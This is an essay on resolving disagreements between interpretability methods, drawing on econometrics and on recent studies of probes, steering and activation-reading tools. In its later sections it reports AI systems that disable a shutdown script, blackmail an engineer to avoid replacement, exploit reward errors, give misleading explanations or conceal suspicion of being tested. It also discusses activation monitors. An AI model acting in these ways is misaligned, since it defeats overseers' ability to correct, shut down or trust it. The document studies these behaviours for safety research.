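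Interpretability researchers could also look for methods with opposite biases. Ablating a component by replacing its output with the constant that harms performance least tends to understate the component's importance, because later layers may compensate. Patching along an optimised direction tends to overstate it, because the search can find a direction that works through dormant pathways. If both methods found a component important, neither bias would explain the agreement well. Agreement between two optimised patches would be much less convincing, because both could overstate the component's importance.

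This defence doesn't help when the methods disagree, which Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, considers the normal situation in science. For example, clinical experience suggested that people caught influenza through close contact, while mathematical models and an outbreak on a grounded aeroplane suggested that it travelled through the air. Stegenga calls robustness "worse than useless" in such cases, because the variety of methods created the difficulty. *Robust and Discordant Evidence* (2022) draws on clinical research to dispute this conclusion.

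Stegenga also distinguishes *inconsistent* results, which contradict each other, from *incongruous* ones, which are not stated in comparable terms. Many mismatches in interpretability are incongruous. For example, a probe's accuracy and the change in a logit difference have no common scale, so comparing them requires assumptions about how the decodability of information relates to the model's use of it.

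Trpin argues in *Against methodological gambling* that scientists who don't know which of their methods to trust do better on average if they withhold judgement when the methods disagree. That seems right for most interpretability research, where another experiment is usually easy to run. Someone who has to act on conflicting results may still have to guess.

### The Hausman test

A formal test from econometrics shows when disagreement is diagnostic. *Specification Tests in Econometrics* (Hausman, 1976) compares two estimates of the same quantity. The first, $b_0$, is the most precise estimate available if a certain assumption holds, but it is biased if the assumption fails. The second, $b_1$, is less precise but unbiased either way.

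Suppose an economist wants to know how much household spending rises with income, but people may misreport their incomes. An ordinary regression line has slope $b_0$, which is too flat if the reported incomes contain random errors. A second estimate, $b_1$, avoids this problem by using a second measure of income whose errors are unrelated to the misreporting, such as an employer's records. If people report their incomes correctly, the two estimates should be close.

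How close depends on the variance of their difference. Both estimates come from the same data, so one might expect to need their correlation. Hausman proved that this is unnecessary, because

$$\mathrm{Var}(b_1 - b_0) = \mathrm{Var}(b_1) - \mathrm{Var}(b_0)$$

when the assumption holds. If $b_0$ were correlated with the difference, one could combine the two into an even more precise estimate, which is impossible because $b_0$ is already the most precise. The test statistic is the squared difference divided by this variance,

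$$m = \frac{(b_1 - b_0)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(b_1) - \mathrm{Var}(b_0)}.$$

If $b_0$ is 0.60 with a standard error of 0.03 and $b_1$ is 0.70 with a standard error of 0.05, then $m = 0.01/0.0016 = 6.25$. In a large sample, a value above 3.84 would occur by chance 5% of the time, so the economist should conclude that $b_0$ is biased. Someone who treated the estimates as independent would add the variances instead of subtracting them, get $m = 2.9$, and fail to detect the bias.

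A small difference between two estimates is reassuring only if the test could have detected a large one. Hausman warns that a small difference with a large standard error just means the test has little power. The same caution applies to agreement between two noisy interpretability methods.

In the original test, one estimate stays reliable when the assumption fails, so the economist learns both that something is wrong and which number to keep. *Hausman Tests*, by Hausman and White, explains that the test can detect a failure even if both estimates are biased, as long as the failure leads them to different values. But the difference then doesn't show which estimate to believe, or whether to believe either. Hausman and White also note Alberto Holly's 1982 result that some failures shift both estimates equally, so there is no difference to detect.

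The first-letter conflict has the structure of Hausman's original test. A linear probe remains valid even if the dictionary fails to recover the model's features, so its disagreement with the latent is evidence against the latent. In Othello-GPT, only the nonlinear probe worked with the wrong labels. But it would also have worked if the representation were curved, so the difference between the probes could not show whether the labels were wrong or the representation was curved. The harmful-intent conflict is ambiguous in the same way, because the ordinary probe can succeed whether the dictionary missed the model's concept or the model never had one.

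The analogy is limited because Hausman's two estimates are of the same quantity, while probes, patching and dictionaries estimate different ones, as Joshi and colleagues point out. These methods therefore have no common value to approach when their assumptions hold, and there is no formula for how large a difference to expect by chance. Holly's result still applies directly. If a model stores a concept nonlinearly, the methods that assume linearity could all miss it and give the same wrong result, that the concept is absent.

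## How to decide which method to trust

An economist who runs Hausman's original test knows in advance which estimate to keep if the two differ, but interpretability researchers rarely know this, so they have to find out which method failed. The seven conflicts suggest an order of checks, starting with those that take the least effort.

### Four checks

1. **Do the methods answer the same question?** If both results could be true of the same network, there is no conflict to explain. This check costs nothing, and it would have settled the argument over tracing and editing.
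2. **Do both results pass their controls?** Compare a probe with one trained on random labels or on an untrained network, and an intervention with a random change of the same size. A null result also needs a positive control.
3. **Which assumptions could explain the difference?** List the assumptions behind each method, which usually means working them out, since few papers state them. Start with those that only one method needs. An assumption that both methods share can still be the culprit if its failure harms only one of them. Both Othello probes used colour labels, for example, but the nonlinear one could work around them.
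4. **What experiment changes only one of those assumptions?** Relabelling the Othello squares left the network, the activations and the type of probe as they were, so the jump in accuracy had only one possible cause. Training a new dictionary on different text with more latents would change several things at once, and an improvement would be hard to explain.

When nobody can run the fourth step, it is better to report both results, each with the narrow claim it supports, than to choose between them.

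The table applies the last two checks to the seven conflicts. The tests in the right-hand column assume that both results have passed their controls.

| Pattern of conflict | Suspect assumptions | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| A nonlinear probe succeeds and a linear one fails | The labels match the network's variables; the concept lies along a direction; the probe does not compute the label itself | Relabel from the network's point of view, retrain the linear probe, and edit along its directions |
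| A probe is accurate, but removing the features closest to its direction changes little | Closeness to the probe picks out the features that matter; the probe reads the intended concept | Rank features by their contribution to the probe's score, and train the probe on prompts that separate the concept from its correlates |
| A probe detects a concept on inputs where its latent is inactive | One latent stands for one concept | Find the latent with the largest effect there, and ablate it with and without its part along the probe's direction |
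| An ordinary probe copes with new data and a probe on a few latents does not | The dictionary kept the information; a few latents can express the concept; the model uses the concept | Run the old probe and a new one on the reconstruction, then remove only the signal that the dictionary missed and watch behaviour |
| Tracing points to one layer and editing works in another | The place that restores a fact is the best place to change it | Edit the same fact at many layers, or change known storage weights and random ones, then try to recover the fact |
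| A component has a large direct effect and a small total effect | Later layers do the same thing after an ablation; the replacement value only deletes information | Recalculate the later layers' direct effects while varying the dose in steps |
| Patching one direction works and patching the whole component does not | The patch uses only pathways that are active on natural inputs | Remove the part of the direction that later computation ignores, and hold later neurons within their natural ranges |

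### A probe that finds hazards the model does not report

An eighth conflict, from medicine, shows how much the checks can establish when nobody has yet run the deciding test. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, asked the language model Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct whether each of 400 short patient messages and case descriptions contained a hazard that needed action. Physicians had judged 144 of the cases hazardous and 256 benign. The model detected 65 of the hazards, or 45%, but a linear probe on its layer 23 activations separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

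Basu and colleagues conclude that the model has near-perfect knowledge of the hazards but often fails to act on it. They tried four ways, which they call arms, of turning that knowledge into better answers.

| Arm | Change to the model | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Concept steering | Set 20 hazard concepts to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Control for arm 1 | Set 20 random concepts to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
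| 2. Dictionary features | Fix 20 hazard-related latents at high values | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Control for arm 2 | Fix random latents | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| 3. Logit lens and patching | Add a direction in layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| 4. Probe and steering | Add a direction in layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Control for arm 4 | Add a random direction in layer 23, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

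Arm 1 used a different model, Steerling-8B, so its results can't show whether Qwen uses the information that the probe detects in it. Steerling passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts that a user can set by hand. These concepts may have little influence on Steerling's answers, since 99.92% of their values were below 0.01.

Arm 3 began with the *logit lens*, which multiplies an activation from the middle of the network by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens score highest. Words such as "ambulance" never ranked near the top, even for hazards that the model went on to identify in its reply. That is weak evidence about what information the model has, because the activation at the last token of a prompt predicts only the first word of the reply. The "patching" that followed is usually called steering, and its direction was the average activation on detected hazards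 minus the average on missed ones. Arm 4 used the same formula one layer later, so the two arms are nearly the same experiment, and their results are similar.

Steering in arm 4 had a real but limited effect. At strength 1 it corrected 5 misses and lost 5 detections, while a random direction corrected 7 and lost 7. At strength 5 it produced a net gain of 10 cases, while the random direction produced a net loss of 6. Basu and colleagues ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at strength 10.

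### Whether the two numbers measure the same thing

The paper gets its gap of 53 percentage points by subtracting one kind of measure from another. The model's 45% is the share of hazards it caught, at the single threshold implied by its replies. The probe's 98.2% is an AUROC, which measures how well it ranks hazards above benign cases across all thresholds. Accuracy is a fairer comparison. The probe classified 96% of the cases correctly and the model 70%, a figure calculated from the paper's counts.

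The 45% detection rate also depends on a list of phrases. A reply counted as a detection if it contained wording such as "call 911" or "call your doctor", so "contact the patient's healthcare provider" did not count. With a refined list, the detection rate rose to 73% and misses fell from 79 to 39, so at least 40 of the misses that steering was supposed to correct now counted as detections.

Basu and colleagues point out that the original list applied equally to steered and unsteered replies, so it shouldn't bias the measured effect of steering. The list may still have affected the steering direction, which they computed from the difference between "detected" and "missed" hazards. Part of this difference could lie in how the model phrases its advice.

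Another difference is that the probe learned from about 320 labelled cases in each round of cross-validation, whereas the model had only a short instruction. The labels cover 21 privacy cases as well as emergencies such as anaphylaxis, and someone who had read only the instruction might classify some cases differently. Asking the model for a plain yes or no and ranking the cases by the logit difference would give an AUROC that could be compared directly with the probe's.

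### What else could explain the gap

The probe may partly be detecting where a case came from. One physician wrote 200 of the cases for the study, and the other 200 were real messages from Medicaid patients.

| | Hazardous | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a physician | 132 | 68 |
| Real messages | 12 | 188 |

A detector that recognised only the source, and called every physician-written case hazardous, would catch 132 of 144 hazards and correctly pass 188 of 256 benign cases. Its AUROC would be

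$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{132}{144} + \tfrac{188}{256}\right) \approx 0.83.$$

This is a calculation from the paper's counts, and nobody has run such a detector. Scoring the probe within each source would be a check, but Basu and colleagues report within-source results only for the models' own answers. Qwen caught 47% of the physician-written hazards and wrongly flagged 32% of the physician-written benign cases, which is only slightly better than guessing.

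The same counts show that source can't be the whole explanation. Pairing each hazardous case with each benign one gives 144 × 256 = 36,864 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.982 means that the probe ranked about 660 of them wrongly. In 132 × 68 + 12 × 188 = 11,232 of the pairs, both cases come from the same source. Even if all the errors were among these, the probe would have ranked about 94% of them correctly. This figure is approximate, because a cross-validated score may be an average over several rounds. The real messages alone supply only 2,256 pairs, so the AUROC on them could be as low as 0.71.

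The probe could also be relying on vocabulary. It already scored 0.96 at layer 0, before the model had done much processing, and the average of a text's activations at that depth is close to a list of its words. With a few hundred labelled examples, a classifier could learn that certain drug names and symptoms go with hazards, even if the model never represented that a particular patient was in danger. Comparing the probe with a classifier trained only on word counts, within the physician-written cases, would show how much the model's processing adds.

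Even if the probe does read the model's judgement of danger, the steering could have failed for reasons unrelated to whether the model uses that judgement. The probe averaged activations over every token in the prompt, while arms 3 and 4 changed only the last position. The steering direction also differed from the probe's direction, and its cosine similarity with the difference between hazardous and benign cases was only 0.50. The steering may also have been weak. The direction had a length of 1. If the activation's 3,584 entries were typically about 1 in size, its length would be about 60, and a push of strength 10 would be about a sixth of that length. The results were still improving at the highest strength tested.

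The dictionary in arm 2 was poor. Basu and colleagues trained its 16,384 latents on only 62,662 token activations, fewer than four per latent. On average, 1,455 latents were active on each token, compared with about 59 in the Gemma Scope dictionary with the "short" problem. With so many active at once, there is little reason to expect a latent to stand for one concept. Basu and colleagues selected the latents that best separated hazardous cases from benign ones, which would also favour latents that detect the source.

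The change in arm 2 had no effect on any of the 144 hazards, and Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for it. Compensation seems unlikely to explain a complete lack of effect, because self-repair in other models was partial and varied from token to token. The intervention also passed the activation through the dictionary, which should have introduced some reconstruction error, yet even doubling the latents' values or fixing random ones changed no classification. An intervention that never took effect would produce the same result, and so might one that changed the wording of replies without adding or removing a listed phrase. Comparing the logits with and without the intervention would distinguish these explanations in minutes.

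A better test of unused knowledge would be to train and test a probe on physician-written cases, then steer along the probe's direction at every token of the prompt, increasing the strength until the replies change. Steering along a random direction at each strength would provide a comparison, and a person would read the replies. If the model began to report the hazards it had missed without also flagging benign cases, the unused-knowledge explanation would be much stronger. At present, the evidence shows that Qwen's activations contain enough information for a trained classifier to find hazards. Basu and colleagues suggest using such a probe to flag cases for human review, but it would first need testing on many more real messages, because 12 hazards are too few to show how it would perform.

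### When the checks leave a tie

Researchers who can't settle a conflict between methods often fall back on a general rule about which evidence to prefer. The most familiar rule in interpretability is to trust causal evidence from interventions over evidence from probes. This is right when the claim is about causes, but only if the intervention has passed its controls. Arm 2 has the form of causal evidence, but its result may reflect only a programming error. A successful intervention can also mislead if it works through a dormant pathway.

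A second rule is to trust the method that does best where the right answer is known. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) built a large test of this kind in *Pando*. They fine-tuned 720 copies of the small model Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named facts. Each copy followed a hidden decision tree that used one to four of those facts. Some copies also learned to explain their decisions truthfully, some to give a false explanation based on other facts, and the rest had no training in explanation.

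A stronger language model then received ten decisions from each copy and guessed the rule. Another model used that guess to predict 90 further decisions. In most conditions, the guessing model also received the output of one interpretability tool on the same ten inputs. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, with an uncertainty of about ±2 points.

| Extra information | No explanation training | Truthful | Misleading |
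|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The copy's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Dictionary features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

The only tools that reliably helped were gradients, which measure how quickly the answer changes when each input changes slightly, and relevance patching, which refines gradients to approximate activation patching. When the model's explanations were truthful, reading them worked better than any tool. This matters for evaluating tools, because a tool may seem to reveal something hidden that the model would have stated if asked, a problem Zhong and colleagues call the *elicitation confounder*.

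Because the researchers knew the rules, they could also check what the tools' scores tracked. Whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule explained an extra 56% of the variance in relevance patching's scores and 19% in gradient scores. It explained only 2% for the logit lens, where the identity of the fact being scored explained 47%. The logit lens's scores mostly reflected what the prompt mentioned, such as a colour, which a person could have seen by reading the prompt.

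A test with known answers shows only that a tool works on that kind of answer. *Pando*'s rules came from brief fine-tuning of a small model and depended on facts stated in the prompt. The dictionaries came from Gemma Scope, whose training didn't include the fine-tuned copies, so they may have lacked latents for the planted rules. Knowing the form of the rule also helped a great deal, and nobody knows that with an ordinary model. A simple search over decision trees that fitted the ten examples, with no access to the model's activations, scored 76% to 79%, close to the best tool.

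### Usefulness and prediction

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith and other members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team propose judging methods by usefulness. They recommend choosing a *proxy task*, a measurable problem that stands in for the real goal, and trying the simplest methods first. The team spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse dictionaries rebuild activations. They now think they learned little from measuring this accuracy, because nobody could tell from a given error how useful a dictionary was. They learned more from tasks such as detecting harmful requests.

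In one of their examples, the rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's alignment tests fell to 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, apparently because the model could tell it was being tested. Subtracting a steering vector for that awareness raised the rate to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and dictionary features did not beat it. In another case, the DeepMind team wanted to know why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. They read its written reasoning, guessed that two conflicting instructions had confused it, and added a sentence saying that shutdown took priority. The model then complied every time, so they never needed to look at its activations.

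Usefulness can help us choose a tool, but it is poor evidence that an explanation is true. Qwen's probe, for example, could be a helpful alarm even if it responds only to vocabulary. The steering result for Sonnet has a similar weakness, because the vector might have caused misbehaviour as a side effect. The DeepMind team acknowledge this problem for this type of experiment, and also warn that a method can succeed on a proxy task but fail at the real goal. For instance, a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" would do well on a poorly designed benchmark.

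Predicting new behaviour comes closer to testing an explanation. If a model makes a coding error because a function's parameter names are misleading, renaming the parameters should prevent the error. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automated such tests with a system called CHIVE. CHIVE samples 30 replies to a prompt, looks for odd behaviour, and runs 5 to 15 experiments that edit the prompt and measure how often the behaviour still occurs.

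Claude Opus 4.8 then received a transcript, a behaviour and one proposed edit, and had to estimate how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. In some conditions, Opus could also make up to five calls to a tool that read the target model's activations. The tool was a sparse autoencoder, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, or a *natural language autoencoder*, which describes an activation in ordinary English. None of the three tools improved Opus's predictions over reading the transcript alone. The result was the same for two target models and with predictors from three model families.

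The tools' outputs sometimes gave Opus a useful hint, but just as often they were misleading or lacked the relevant information. Karvonen and colleagues found that the outputs usually mentioned both the suspected cause and the behaviour, which the transcript already showed, but almost never stated that one caused the other. As with the logit lens in *Pando*, tools that report what an activation contains did little to identify causes. Gradients did better in *Pando*, but the main CHIVE comparison did not include them among its three tools, so it is unclear whether they would help there.

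Most of the CHIVE behaviours were simple, and anyone able to run the model could check the answer by editing the prompt. Anthropic mainly uses these tools for questions where no such check exists, such as whether a model believed it was breaking a rule. Karvonen and colleagues argue that claims of this kind often imply an unstated prediction. If someone reports that a model regarded bypassing a permission as legitimate, the report is reassuring only if the model would have held back had it thought the bypass illegitimate. They recommend testing such predictions by changing the prompt or the activations, and treating a causal claim as only suggestive until then.

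Each of these rules answers a different question.

| Rule | Question it can settle | Main way it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Causal evidence first | Can this part of the network change the output? | The intervention has no effect for technical reasons, or works through an unnatural pathway |
| Known answers | Can the method find this kind of mechanism at all? | Real mechanisms differ from planted ones |
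| Usefulness | Which tool should I use for this job? | The tool works for a reason unrelated to the explanation |
| Prediction | Does the explanation hold beyond the cases that suggested it? | A rival explanation makes the same prediction |

Prediction and intervention work best together for settling a dispute about mechanism. The researcher finds an edit whose result the two explanations predict differently, writes down both predictions, and then makes the edit. Cases with known answers are most useful beforehand, for measuring how often a method is wrong.

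### Checking descriptions written in plain English

Natural language autoencoders are a hard case for any of these rules, because their output is easy to read and often partly false. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how Anthropic trains and checks them. One copy of a language model, the verbaliser $V$, turns an activation $h$ into a few short paragraphs. Another copy, the reconstructor $R$, turns the text back into an activation, and training minimises

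$$\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert_2^2.$$

The finished systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations, but a high score doesn't require the descriptions to be true. On ordinary passages, the descriptions often invented details, such as a quotation that the passage didn't contain. Claims were more reliable when they described the general theme rather than specifics, or when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check claims about the text against the passage itself, but they had no comparable way to check claims about what the model was planning.

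For those claims they turned to other methods, which vary in how independent they are of the verbaliser.

| Claim in the description | Independent check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 plans to end a line of verse with "rabbit" | Edit the description to mention a mouse, and steer along the difference between the two reconstructions | The rhyme changed as intended about half the time |
| It knows that the prompt rewards even numbers | Change "reward" to "penalty" in the description, and steer in the same way | Odd answers increased more than with a random vector |
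| It reports its own sum, 491, and ignores a calculator's wrong answer, 492 | Trace the influence of dictionary features on the reply | The model attended more to its earlier answer |
| It treats the writer of an English message as a Russian speaker | Replace "vodka" with "champagne", then search the training data | It still replied in Russian, and the search found English prompts paired with untranslated foreign replies |

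The training data are the most independent evidence, because no flaw in reading activations could have put those examples in the data. Dictionary features come from the same network's activations, so both methods might miss a concept that is hard to read from them. The steering tests depend on the reconstructor, which was trained together with the verbaliser, but the original model produced the responses. The number test is the more convincing of the two steering tests. An edit that mentions a mouse might just make the word "mouse" more likely, whereas the edit about rewards contained no instruction to choose an odd number. That result was fragile, though, and didn't seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

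Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions reveal that a model suspects it is being tested, even if it never writes this down. They couldn't observe the suspicion directly, so they changed things that should raise or lower it. The descriptions mentioned testing more often on test prompts than on real use. They also mentioned it more when the researchers steered the model towards suspicion and less when they steered it away, and mentions tended to fall as the prompts became more realistic. This is good evidence that the descriptions track something related to suspicion, but not that they measure its strength.

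The descriptions conflicted with the model's own writing in one test, where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Its replies mentioned suspecting a test more often than the descriptions did. The researchers had described only 50 tokens from replies several thousand tokens long, so they could easily have missed the relevant passage. But even the descriptions of tokens right beside the written suspicion did not mention it. The absence of a concept from a description is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't representing it.

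A tool can help on one task and not on another. In an audit of a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit errors in its reward system, automated investigators with a natural language autoencoder could find the root cause without seeing the training data. Dictionary features did not reliably help. Neither tool helped on the CHIVE questions. These results are compatible because the audit involved finding an unusual idea the model held, while the CHIVE questions were about whether one part of a prompt caused a behaviour. An auditor could reasonably use the autoencoder's descriptions to suggest explanations and then test them with interventions.

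*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explains why Anthropic still wants tools that read activations. The company's interpretability team worries that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. No tool beat reading the transcript in the CHIVE comparison, but the result may be different for models that write less down.
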